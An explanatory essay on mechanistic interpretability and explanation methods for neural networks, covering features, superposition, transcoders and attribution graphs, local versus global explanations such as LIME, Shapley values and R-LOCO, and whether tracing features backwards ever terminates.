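# Local and global explanations of neural networks, and when tracing features backwards comes to an end

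## Features, circuits and what it means to trace one back

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Nobody writes those steps by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers only have to design the training process, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. A network can therefore work well while the people who built it do not know how it works.

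Researchers in mechanistic interpretability break a neural network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Some of their explanations are local, which means roughly that they concern a single output, and others are global and concern behaviour over many inputs. For both kinds, a researcher often picks a part of the network, asks what made it active, and answers by pointing to earlier parts. This can end in something the researcher understands, or it can leave the earlier parts to be explained in turn.

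### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer becomes the input of the next. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with its own weighted sum and output.

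The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The values that the layers compute from an input are called activations, which change with the input. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the journal *Distill*, compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. In that comparison, the activations are the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

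### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A surname such as Malkowski may be split into two or three tokens, with "kowski" as the last. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of a running total, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

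A transformer consists of many blocks, and each block adds to the total twice. If h is the total before the block, then:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next block starts from h″. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head reads from the residual stream at some tokens and writes to the stream at another. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's work has two separable parts, which positions it reads from and what it carries over from them. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer applies the same calculation at each position and moves nothing between them. It spreads the stream's numbers over a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear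 function and compresses the result back to the stream's size.

After the last block, a final set of weights converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers between the embedding and the logits.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central to the field. A researcher can credit each term in the sum to the component that produced it.

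### Why neurons make poor units

Neurons are mostly poor components to credit in an explanation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who knows that this neuron was active knows very little about what the network detected. According to Sharkey and colleagues, larger components are no better, because attention heads are also polysemantic and whole layers are too coarse.

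So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "this word is a surname", usually as a direction in its activations. A direction gives each neuron a weight, which can be positive, negative or zero. The feature is active to the degree that the current activations match this pattern of weights. A neuron with a single clear meaning is the special case in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight.

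The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. An active feature then looks like a faint activation of several others, but the network can tolerate this noise as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but began to store more as the features became rarer.

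Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons can also arise for other reasons, which Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron fires for just one of the four, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two of them, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

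The notion of a feature is also looser than its definition suggests. Elhage and colleagues weighed three working definitions and thought it wise not to commit to any of them too early. Barez and colleagues say that a direction should match a concept and that turning it up or down should also change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. They warn that even such a direction may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept. For example, finding a direction that makes a model refuse requests does not show that the model represents refusal nowhere else. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description that people add afterwards.

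### How researchers extract features

Nobody knows the recipes in advance. To find them, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first.

The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations at one place in the model into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each input with few features. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons and extracted sets of between 512 and 131,072 features.

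Features found by a fitting procedure reflect that procedure's faults. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. They also report that a specific feature can replace a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may be inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active instead. A researcher who trusted the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the letter.

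Sparse autoencoders are also limited for tracing because they describe what the activations contain at one point in the network, not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it. The effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its strength changes from input to input.

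Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get round this with the transcoder, a wider, sparsely active substitute that learns to imitate the MLP layer itself. It receives the layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output, in two stages:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds the feature activations, and the W's and b's are learned in training. Each feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the stream when it is active. The path from an earlier feature to a later one no longer has to pass through the neurons.

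The substitution would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to understand than those of an autoencoder. To check, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters and judged them in shuffled order, without knowing which kind each one was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The sample is small and the raters developed the method, so the result supports only the claim that transcoder features are about as easy to understand. A larger reservation is that a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, so what a researcher learns from it applies to the original network only as far as the approximation holds.

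### Circuits

*Zoom In*, an earlier article in *Distill*, defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Later authors also allow whole attention heads or MLP layers as parts. Such a set is a circuit because its members together produce some behaviour.

The standard example is a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, attention heads in an earlier and a later layer can together make the model predict C. The later head, known as an induction head, attends from the second B to the C that followed the first B and raises C's logit. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits this account because the later head depends on information that the earlier one has moved.

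### One step backwards

With transcoders in place, a single backward step is simple arithmetic. Take an invented case. A model is reading about the Malkowski cousins, and a late feature, "this text is about a Polish family", is active. A researcher asks why. Two earlier features at the same token feed into it:

| Earlier feature | Its activation | Its connection to the late feature | Contribution |
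|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surname | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mention of relatives | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The contribution is the product of the two numbers before it, as in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues. The activation is specific to this prompt, while the connection comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt. If the earlier feature is at a different token, its contribution passes through an attention head and also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token. The two contributions add up to an input of 1.0. Researchers call this way of dividing a result among its causes attribution. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that makes the sum exact on the prompt under study. Each feature's input equals the total contribution from everything earlier, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

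On this input, the surname feature supplied four fifths of what drove the late feature, even though the relatives feature has the stronger connection to it. The researcher can also predict what would happen if either feature were removed. If the late feature's threshold is 0.5, removing the relatives feature lowers its input to 0.8, and it stays active, a little more weakly. Removing the surname feature lowers its input to 0.2, and it switches off. A feature's share of the input can therefore differ from the effect of removing it, since the surname feature supplies only four fifths of the input but removing it stops all of the late feature's activity.

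Because the contribution was measured on one sentence, we still don't know whether a different feature, such as one for English surnames, would also activate the late feature on another input, or whether the Polish surname feature is active on some inputs where the late feature is not. Dunefsky and colleagues raise nearly this case. We also don't know whether the original network works this way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with transcoders in it may reach the same output by a different mechanism, so they disturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the trace. When attention has carried information from one token to another, their method accounts for that information but not for why the head attended to the token it came from.

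The step also took the surname feature's activation of 4.0 as given. Dunefsky and colleagues deal with this by repeating the procedure. They treat each earlier feature that matters as a new target and look for the features that activated it, keeping only the largest contributions each time. Repeating such steps back to the prompt produces the diagrams known as attribution graphs.

When the researcher asked why one feature was active, a single step back gave the names of two earlier features, with a number for each. It is unclear whether that step explains anything on its own.

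## What makes an explanation local or global

The step back from the "Polish family" feature covered one set of connections on one sentence. The words "local" and "global" refer to the inputs. A local explanation describes what a network does on one input or inputs close to it, and a global explanation describes what it does over a whole stated range of inputs. This range is easy to confuse with how much of the network an explanation covers, because an explanation of a single connection also sounds "local".

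### A simple model that fits on a region

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give both terms a formal definition. They train networks to predict which of two recipes a person prefers, and then look for a short list of logical rules that makes the same predictions. The rule list is a second, simpler model. It counts as an explanation of the network on a region of inputs if it meets two conditions:

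L(T, f, A) ≤ L_best(A) + ε

Ω(T) ≤ κ

Here f is the network, T is the simple model and A is the region. L measures how badly T's outputs match the network's on A, and L_best(A) is the lowest error any model of the same type as T achieves on A. Ω measures complexity, for example the number of rules. The researcher chooses the tolerances ε and κ.

For a local explanation, A is a ball containing every input within distance r of one input x*. For a global explanation, A is the whole task-relevant region, such as all the inputs the network is meant to handle. A global rule list therefore has to predict the network's choice for any pair of recipes, while a local one only has to predict it for pairs similar to a particular pair.

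Local and global explanations differ only in the size of A, the set of inputs they have to be right about, so there are many cases in between. The set has to contain more than one input, because a model that always repeats the network's output for a single input has no error on that input and almost no complexity, but it explains nothing. Even a local explanation has to be right about inputs that differ slightly from the one in question, and the researcher has to decide which differences count as slight.

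The error condition is also weaker than it looks, because T only has to come close to the best candidate of its type. If every linear model fits a network badly, the best of them still qualifies as an explanation. A researcher who calls something an explanation in this sense should therefore also report its error.

*Why this and not that?* (2025) points out that some authors use "global" for a rule that explains any input meeting a certain condition, while others reserve it for an account of the whole classifier. "The network ranks recipes with chilli lower" is global only in the first sense, because it doesn't cover recipes without chilli. Under the definition above, the disagreement is about which region A the researcher has stated.

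### LIME

The idea of fitting a simple model around one input goes back to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain how a classifier labels a document, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, using at most a fixed number of words. The fit minimises

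Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a copy, z′ lists which words it still contains, f is the classifier and g is the linear model. The weight π(z) is largest for copies that closely resemble the original and fades as they become less similar. LIME's neighbourhood therefore has no sharp edge, and a width setting takes the place of the radius r.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Explaining a single output was enough to show that the accuracy figure was not trustworthy.

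Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a variable can matter near one input and not elsewhere, so an explanation that fits a classifier well locally may not fit it well globally. They add that a good global fit would imply a good local one. This is true if the explanation's error is small at every input, but an explanation with a small average error over a large region can still be badly wrong around a particular input.

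A LIME explanation also depends heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) trained a model on 80% of a set of 1,000 German credit records and applied LIME to its predictions for the rest. When they repeated the analysis with half the width, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a variable that had counted in favour of a prediction now counted against it, or the reverse. Neither width is the correct one, so a LIME explanation is incomplete without a description of the neighbourhood it applies to.

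### Regions between one input and all of them

Shapley values are the other widely used way to explain single predictions. They start from the average prediction and reveal the input's variables one at a time. A variable's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order. (This literature calls input variables "features", but they are not features in the earlier sense.)

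Amoukou and Brunel show with a simple function how this can go wrong. All variables are independent and lie between −1 and 1:

f = X1 + X2 if X6 ≤ 0

f = X3 + X4 if X6 > 0

When X6 is negative and both X1 and X3 equal 1, X3 has no influence on the output, yet its Shapley value is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for X1. In half of the possible orders, X3 comes before X6. While X6 is still unknown, there is a 50% chance that X3 affects the output, so learning that X3 is 1 raises the expected prediction by 0.5. In the other orders it changes nothing, so the average is 0.25.

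Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure and prove that it can arise for any function that is linear within box-shaped regions. ReLU networks are also linear within regions, but the regions are generally not boxes, so the theorem does not cover them directly. Whether the score for X3 is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Shapley values compare one input with the average over all inputs, and for that comparison X3 is informative until X6 is known. But they are not local in the sense of describing the function in a small ball around that input, because they also depend on its behavior far away.

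Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), uses regions larger than a ball and smaller than the whole input space. For each variable, it trains one model with the variable and one without it, and records how much worse the prediction for each input is without the variable. This gives each input a list of importance scores. R-LOCO groups inputs with similar lists and averages the scores within each group to explain every input in it.

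The comparison used three functions for which the right answer was known. The first was the function above, the second added curved terms, and the third added products of variables. If k variables truly contributed to an output, the score was the share of them that appeared among a method's top k. LOCO, the global version of R-LOCO, takes a single average over all inputs.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved terms | Products of variables |
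|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Local Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

In all three functions, each variable in the scoring contributes to at most half of the outputs, so a single ranking for all inputs can't score above 0.50. Although LIME and Shapley values are designed to explain single outputs, they mostly did worse than such a ranking on this test. LIME scored above 0.50 only on the first function, and Shapley values never did.

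The test suits R-LOCO, since all three functions consist of separate regions with their own formulas. Real data has no known answers, so Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked variables to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On a California dataset it did best for the top three variables, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that. The models in these tests were ensembles of decision trees, and it is not yet known how well R-LOCO would work on a large neural network.

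### Local explanations that average to zero

A natural way to get a global explanation is to average many local ones. For example, if f = x1·x2 and each variable is either −1 or 1, the gradient for x1 is x2. This gradient is the rate at which the output changes as x1 increases while x2 stays fixed.

| x1 | x2 | Output | Gradient for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
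| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Flipping x1 flips the output on all four inputs, but the gradients for x1 average to zero, as if it had no effect. The same is true of x2. Each local explanation is correct, but their average does not explain the function.

The best single linear fit to all four inputs is the constant 0, which is wrong by 1 on every input. If the candidate explanations were all linear, this constant would still qualify as a global explanation under the definition of Fossemò and colleagues.

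*REPID* (2022) calls this problem aggregation bias and traces it to interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Without interactions, averaging over the other variables loses nothing. The spread of the local effects can reveal the problem, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses their variance to measure how strongly a variable interacts with others. For x1, the mean effect is 0 but the variance is 1, so a researcher who looked at both would see that x1 has local effects that cancel out in the mean.

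Another remedy is to split the inputs into regions where the local effects agree, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) does. If we split on x2, the effect of x1 is 1 wherever x2 is 1, and −1 wherever x2 is −1. Each statement covers only some inputs, but together they cover all of them. *Effector* (2024), a software package for such analyses, likewise describes regional explanations as covering the whole input space in finer detail.

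Finding the right split automatically is not always easy. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that R-LOCO fails on a function that equals x1·x2 when each input is −1 or 1. If either variable is missing, the best prediction is 0, so both variables have the same importance on all four inputs, and R-LOCO has no differences to group the inputs by. They propose adding the signed difference between the full prediction and the prediction without the variable, but this doesn't work on these four inputs. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same output and so receive identical scores, even though raising x1 lowers the output at (1, −1) and raises it at (−1, 1).

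An older method, Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), clusters local explanations instead of averaging them all (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*). It starts with a list of importance scores for each input, which can come from LIME or a similar method. It drops the signs and rescales each list to add up to 1. Two lists are far apart if they rank important variables in a different order. GAM groups the lists by this distance and reports the most central list in each group, along with the number of inputs in the group.

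One test of GAM used a small network with two input variables, A and B. Only A was informative for half of the inputs, and only B for the other half. From LIME's scores for 2,000 inputs, GAM found a group of 953 in which A had 93% of the importance and a group of 1,047 in which B had 95%. An average over all the inputs would have given A and B roughly equal importance and hidden the two groups.

However, the result depended on the local method. When Ibrahim and colleagues replaced LIME with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members. Because the clusters summarise the local explanations, any errors in those explanations carry over. GAM also loses information when it drops the signs. On x1·x2, gradient scores would give each variable half the importance on every input. That is better than zero, but it doesn't show that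 the output depends on whether the two variables agree.

### Which kind is harder to compute

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) showed that a global explanation is often no harder to find than a local one, even though it has to hold for every input. They studied explanations that come with a guarantee, for models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1.

The central notion is a sufficient set of input variables. A set is locally sufficient for an input if fixing those variables at their current values keeps the output the same, however the other variables change. It is globally sufficient if it is locally sufficient for every input. Suppose a model with two binary inputs outputs 1 when x1 or x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), x1 alone is sufficient, and so is x2 alone. On (0, 0), only the two together are sufficient, so the only globally sufficient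 set contains both.

Bassan and colleagues compared local and global versions of five questions. In the table, "harder" means the question belongs to a higher complexity class, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. An MLP here is a whole network made of such layers. The results for trees also cover a more general kind of decision diagram.

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | MLPs |
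|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Global harder | Same | Same |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Global harder | Local harder | Local harder |
| How often does fixing this set keep the output? | Same | Same | Same |
| Is this variable redundant? | Same | Local harder | Local harder |
| Is this variable necessary? | Same | Same | Global harder |

Linear models fit the usual intuition that local explanations are easier to compute than global ones. For a single input, a variable's weight and value determine exactly how much it contributes, so a program can quickly select the strongest contributors. Across all inputs, even a variable with a small weight may change the model's decision for some rare combination of the other variables' values. Checking for such a combination amounts to a version of the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

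In the other two columns, the local problem is, surprisingly, harder than the global one. For decision trees, a program can find the smallest globally sufficient set in polynomial time, while the local version is NP-complete. For MLPs, both versions are hard, but the local one is harder. This is because the number of minimal locally sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of variables, whereas there is only one minimal globally sufficient set.

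If S1 and S2 are both globally sufficient, then the variables they share are globally sufficient by themselves. Suppose two inputs agree on the shared variables. We can build a third input that matches the first on S1 and the second on S2. It must have the same output as each of them, so their outputs are equal. A program can therefore start with all the variables, drop any it can do without, in any order, and always arrive at the same set. The argument fails for local sufficiency because a set that is sufficient for one input need not be sufficient for the other.

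In MLPs, by contrast, necessity is harder to check globally than locally. A variable is necessary for one output exactly when changing that variable alone can change the output, which a program can check with a single test. To show that the variable is necessary for every input, the program has to rule out exceptions among all possible inputs.

A set that is easy to find may still be uninformative. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that globally sufficient sets often include nearly all the variables, since a variable can be left out only if it never matters. They therefore study a looser version, in which fixing the set has to preserve the output only with some minimum probability, averaged over inputs in the global case. A minimal global set is again easier to find than a local one, because fixing another variable never makes the output less predictable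 on average, though it can on a particular input. In the example above, the input (0, 1) has output 1, as do three quarters of all inputs, but fixing x1 at 0 lowers that share to a half.

These results all describe worst cases and concern the choice of input variables. They don't show whether the inside of a network is easier to explain locally or globally.

### How much of the network an account covers

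LIME, R-LOCO and GAM relate inputs to outputs and leave out everything in between. Explanations that do refer to the inside of a network also differ in how far they trace causes. Whether local or global, they can be direct-cause, naming only the immediate causes of a component's activity, or end-to-end, following the causes from input to output.

| | Direct-cause | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Local | On the Malkowski sentence, the surname feature supplied 0.8 of the late feature's input of 1.0 | A full trace of one prompt, from its tokens to the output |
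| Global | The fixed weight of 0.2 between the surname feature and the late feature | A complete account of a tiny network that computes x1·x2 |

The tiny network needs only two ReLU neurons to give the right output on all four inputs:

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1

One neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, and the other only when both are −1. In either case the active neuron contributes 2 and the output is 1. When the inputs differ, neither neuron is active and the output is −1. This explanation covers every permitted pair of inputs and every step of the calculation, which is feasible because there are only four pairs and two neurons.

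In a language model, explaining one step for every prompt, or many steps for one prompt, is far easier than explaining many steps for every prompt. The fixed connection between two features, which researchers call a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt, but it covers only one step and doesn't explain what activates the earlier feature. A full trace of one prompt covers many steps, but another prompt may use a different circuit. Testing an explanation on more prompts and tracing it further back through the network are separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

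## Does explaining a feature by earlier features ever finish?

Tracing an explanation further back is worthwhile only if the tracing gets somewhere. A researcher who explains the "Polish family" feature by the surname feature can expect someone to ask why the surname feature was active, and then to ask the same about whatever the answer names. There is an argument that this never ends. It has three premises:

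1. To explain a feature's activity is to name what produced it.
2. Whatever the researcher names needs explaining as well.
3. What the researcher names is always another feature.

If all three are true, explaining a feature only raises the same question about an earlier one, and the researcher could take any number of steps without finishing. The argument fails, but the reasons it fails don't guarantee that a backward trace explains anything.

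### When a regress is a problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Philosophers call a regress vicious if it counts against the theory that produces it, and harmless otherwise. For example, every natural number has a successor, and few people object to the infinite series that results. The claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause also produces an infinite series, but it conflicts with good evidence that the past is finite. Infinitely many events could fit into a finite past only if the gaps between them became arbitrarily short, and there is some reason to think they can't.

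The verdict can also depend on what someone wanted explained. The encyclopedia discusses a regress that goes back to the philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose we say that an apple is red because it is bound to the property of redness. "The apple is bound to redness" is a statement of the same kind, so it seems to need a further binding, and so on. The series doesn't help anyone who doesn't understand what it means for a thing to have a property, because every answer uses that notion. But someone who understands the notion and only wants to know what makes the statement true can point to a single fact about the apple that makes every statement in the series true.

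The explanation "feature 4,012 was active because feature 877 was active" is useless to a researcher who doesn't know what either feature represents, and adding that feature 877 was active because of feature 215 doesn't help. If the researcher already understands feature 877, one step may be enough. An endless chain of features would therefore defeat an attempt to find out what features represent, but it could be harmless for finding out what activated a particular one.

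### Every chain reaches the input

The chain is not endless in any case. Only earlier layers can affect a feature, and a network has finitely many of them. GPT-3's 96 blocks each add to the residual stream twice, so a backward chain takes at most 192 steps to reach the embeddings. The network looks up each embedding directly from its token, so no earlier feature had to be active first. So it is false that a researcher can only ever name another feature. (When researchers use transcoders, a chain can also break off earlier, at an error node, which stands for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.)

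Each chain is short, but there are many of them because an influence can pass through the layer or bypass it along the residual stream at each of the 192 additions. That makes 2¹⁹² routes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, even if we count each layer as a single component and ignore movement between tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues' method keeps only the largest contributions at each step, so it has to leave out nearly all of these routes.

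A harder case is a model that reads its own earlier output. A language model writes one token at a time, and its input for each new token is all the text so far. Suppose a user asks for a story about a family, and the model soon introduces the Malkowskis. A thousand tokens later, the "Polish family" feature is active. The trace ends at the tokens of the surname, which the model wrote, not the user. To explain those tokens, the researcher has to trace their logits back through the earlier runs of the network that produced them, and may arrive at tokens the model wrote even earlier.

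This chain is much longer, but it still ends. Each run receives only tokens that existed before it, so tracing a token to the run that produced it always leads to an earlier run, and eventually to the user's request. With 1,000 runs of 192 steps each, a chain can have at most about 192,000 steps inside the network.

Between runs, the chain also passes through a program outside the network. This program usually picks each of the language model's tokens at random, according to probabilities computed from the logits. If the token "Mal" had a probability of 30%, a trace can explain that probability, but not why the random draw produced "Mal". A trace also can't explain why the user wanted a story about a family, because the user's reasons lie outside the network.

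### A complete trace can explain very little

Every neural network has at least one explanation that ends, which is the full record of its computation on one input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. If the network f turns the input x into the output y, this record is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is usually a poor explanation, however, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

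An extreme case is a network that computes a hash function. Hash functions turn a message into a short string of digits, and any small change to the message scrambles the string. Real ones are complicated, but a toy version squares a four-digit number, writes the square with eight digits and keeps the middle four. For example, the square of 1234 is 01522756, so the result is 5227. The toy version does this for four rounds, each starting from the previous result.

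| Round | Starting from 1234 | Starting from 1235 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5227 | 5252 |
| 2 | 3215 | 5835 |
| 3 | 3362 | 0472 |
| 4 | 3030 | 2227 |

Suppose a network applies this rule, and someone asks why its output for 1234 begins with a 3. The full trace explains every step, and each step is school arithmetic, but the trace only repeats the calculation. It doesn't identify anything about 1234 that accounts for the 3, and it doesn't help predict the output for 1235. By contrast, we can summarize the trace of the two-neuron network that computes x1·x2 on the input (1, 1) as "the two inputs agree", and this summary also gives the right output for (−1, −1). As far as anyone knows, a good hash function has no such summary. The explanation is unsatisfying even though there is nothing left to trace, so an endless regress can't be the reason.

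The toy network as a whole is still easy to explain. "Square the number and keep the middle four digits, four times over" is a global explanation that covers every input. Only the question about the 3 has no better answer than the trace. Failing to find a short explanation of one output therefore doesn't show that the network as a whole lacks one. For language models, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for compact explanations that use the features the network learned, but this leaves open how compact an explanation has to be.

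### Where explanations bottom out

Scientists in other fields do not explain everything they mention, and philosophers have studied where they stop. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a set-up to a finish. One example is how a signal crosses from one neuron to the next. The first neuron releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The description begins with the first neuron's signal. It is reasonable to ask why that neuron was active, but answering that requires a different explanation.

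A description can also stop at a certain level of detail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that biologists may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. The philosopher Stuart Glennan, whose view Machamer and colleagues discuss, holds that such explanations continue down to the fundamental laws of physics. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, accepts that physics underlies every mechanism but thinks that explanations rarely benefit from going that far. Drawing on Machamer and colleagues, Rabiza concludes that explanations end at parts that a field regards as fundamental or unproblematic, and that people's interests determine the lowest level.

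On this view, whether a feature needs further explanation depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who wants to know why a model mentioned Warsaw may be satisfied with "it detected a Polish surname", but someone who studies how models recognise Polish surnames needs to explain that detection too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect the right level of detail to vary with the purpose, since a person who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour needs more precision than one who wants to steer it roughly.

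An unproblematic part can still have a further explanation, unlike a brute fact, which has none. The surname feature, for example, has causes that a researcher could look for. For someone who studies only the network, the user's prompt and the result of a random draw are effectively brute facts, because nothing inside the network explains them.

If people's interests decide where explanations end, researchers can choose which features to leave unexplained, but they still have to be right about what those features do. Suppose the "surname" feature actually responds to any word that ends in "ski". A researcher who took that feature for granted would be surprised to find the "Polish family" feature active on an article about après-ski.

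### Simpler jobs at each step

Philosophers of mind have long dealt with a similar regress. Suppose someone explains vision by saying that the eyes project a picture onto a screen in the head, and that a little man, or homunculus, looks at the screen. The homunculus then has to be able to see, so he needs a screen and a homunculus of his own. The explanation fails because it assumes the ability it is meant to explain.

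The usual reply is that homunculi are harmless as long as each one does a simpler job than the whole. One might only detect edges, and another might only compare the edges from the two eyes. Simpler homunculi can do parts of these jobs, and so on down to jobs so simple that a switch could do them.

Explanations by features can work in the same way. Recognising that a text is about a Polish family is fairly hard. Detecting a Polish surname is easier, detecting "Mal" followed by "kowski" is easier still, and recognising the token "kowski" takes only a lookup. Each step back leads to a part that does less, so the researcher is making progress.

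By contrast, suppose that five layers in a row each contain a "Polish family" feature, and that each after the first is active because of the one before. Tracing back through these layers explains how the information reached the last layer, but not how the model computed it. The trace only starts to explain that at the first of the five layers, where the feature depends on the surname and the mention of relatives.

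It is worth checking at each step whether the earlier features do simpler jobs than the feature they are meant to explain. This requires knowing what the earlier features do, and researchers can mislabel them. Even when the jobs are simple, the explanation may not be illuminating. Every step of a hash function is simple, but it is hard to understand how the steps combine. The reply to the homunculus problem shows that a network can recognise Polish families without a part that already has that whole ability, but not that a person will be able to understand how all the parts work together.

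### Explanations that start partway through

Explaining a feature by its direct causes may be enough if a researcher can stop at a part that needs no further explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that people normally explain events by their closest causes, because a complete account of a complex process would be a burden. However, some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for end-to-end explanations.

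Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, which can help a model continue the sequence ABABA with B. Pointing to these heads identifies a cause of the prediction, but an end-to-end explanation would also have to include how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting B. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out in 2024 that few researchers had adopted this standard, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

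Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Machamer and colleagues also expect a complete description of a mechanism to have no gaps. If its stages are A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and there is a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. But Machamer and colleagues let a mechanism start at any set-up that suits the question, so an explanation can begin in the middle of a network and still have no gaps between its start and finish.

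Whether an explanation can start partway through the model depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Knowing what an induction head adds to the residual stream may be enough to predict what happens when someone switches the head off. But the researcher needs to know what earlier parts of the model supply to the head in order to predict which texts will make it respond as if there were a repetition when there is none.

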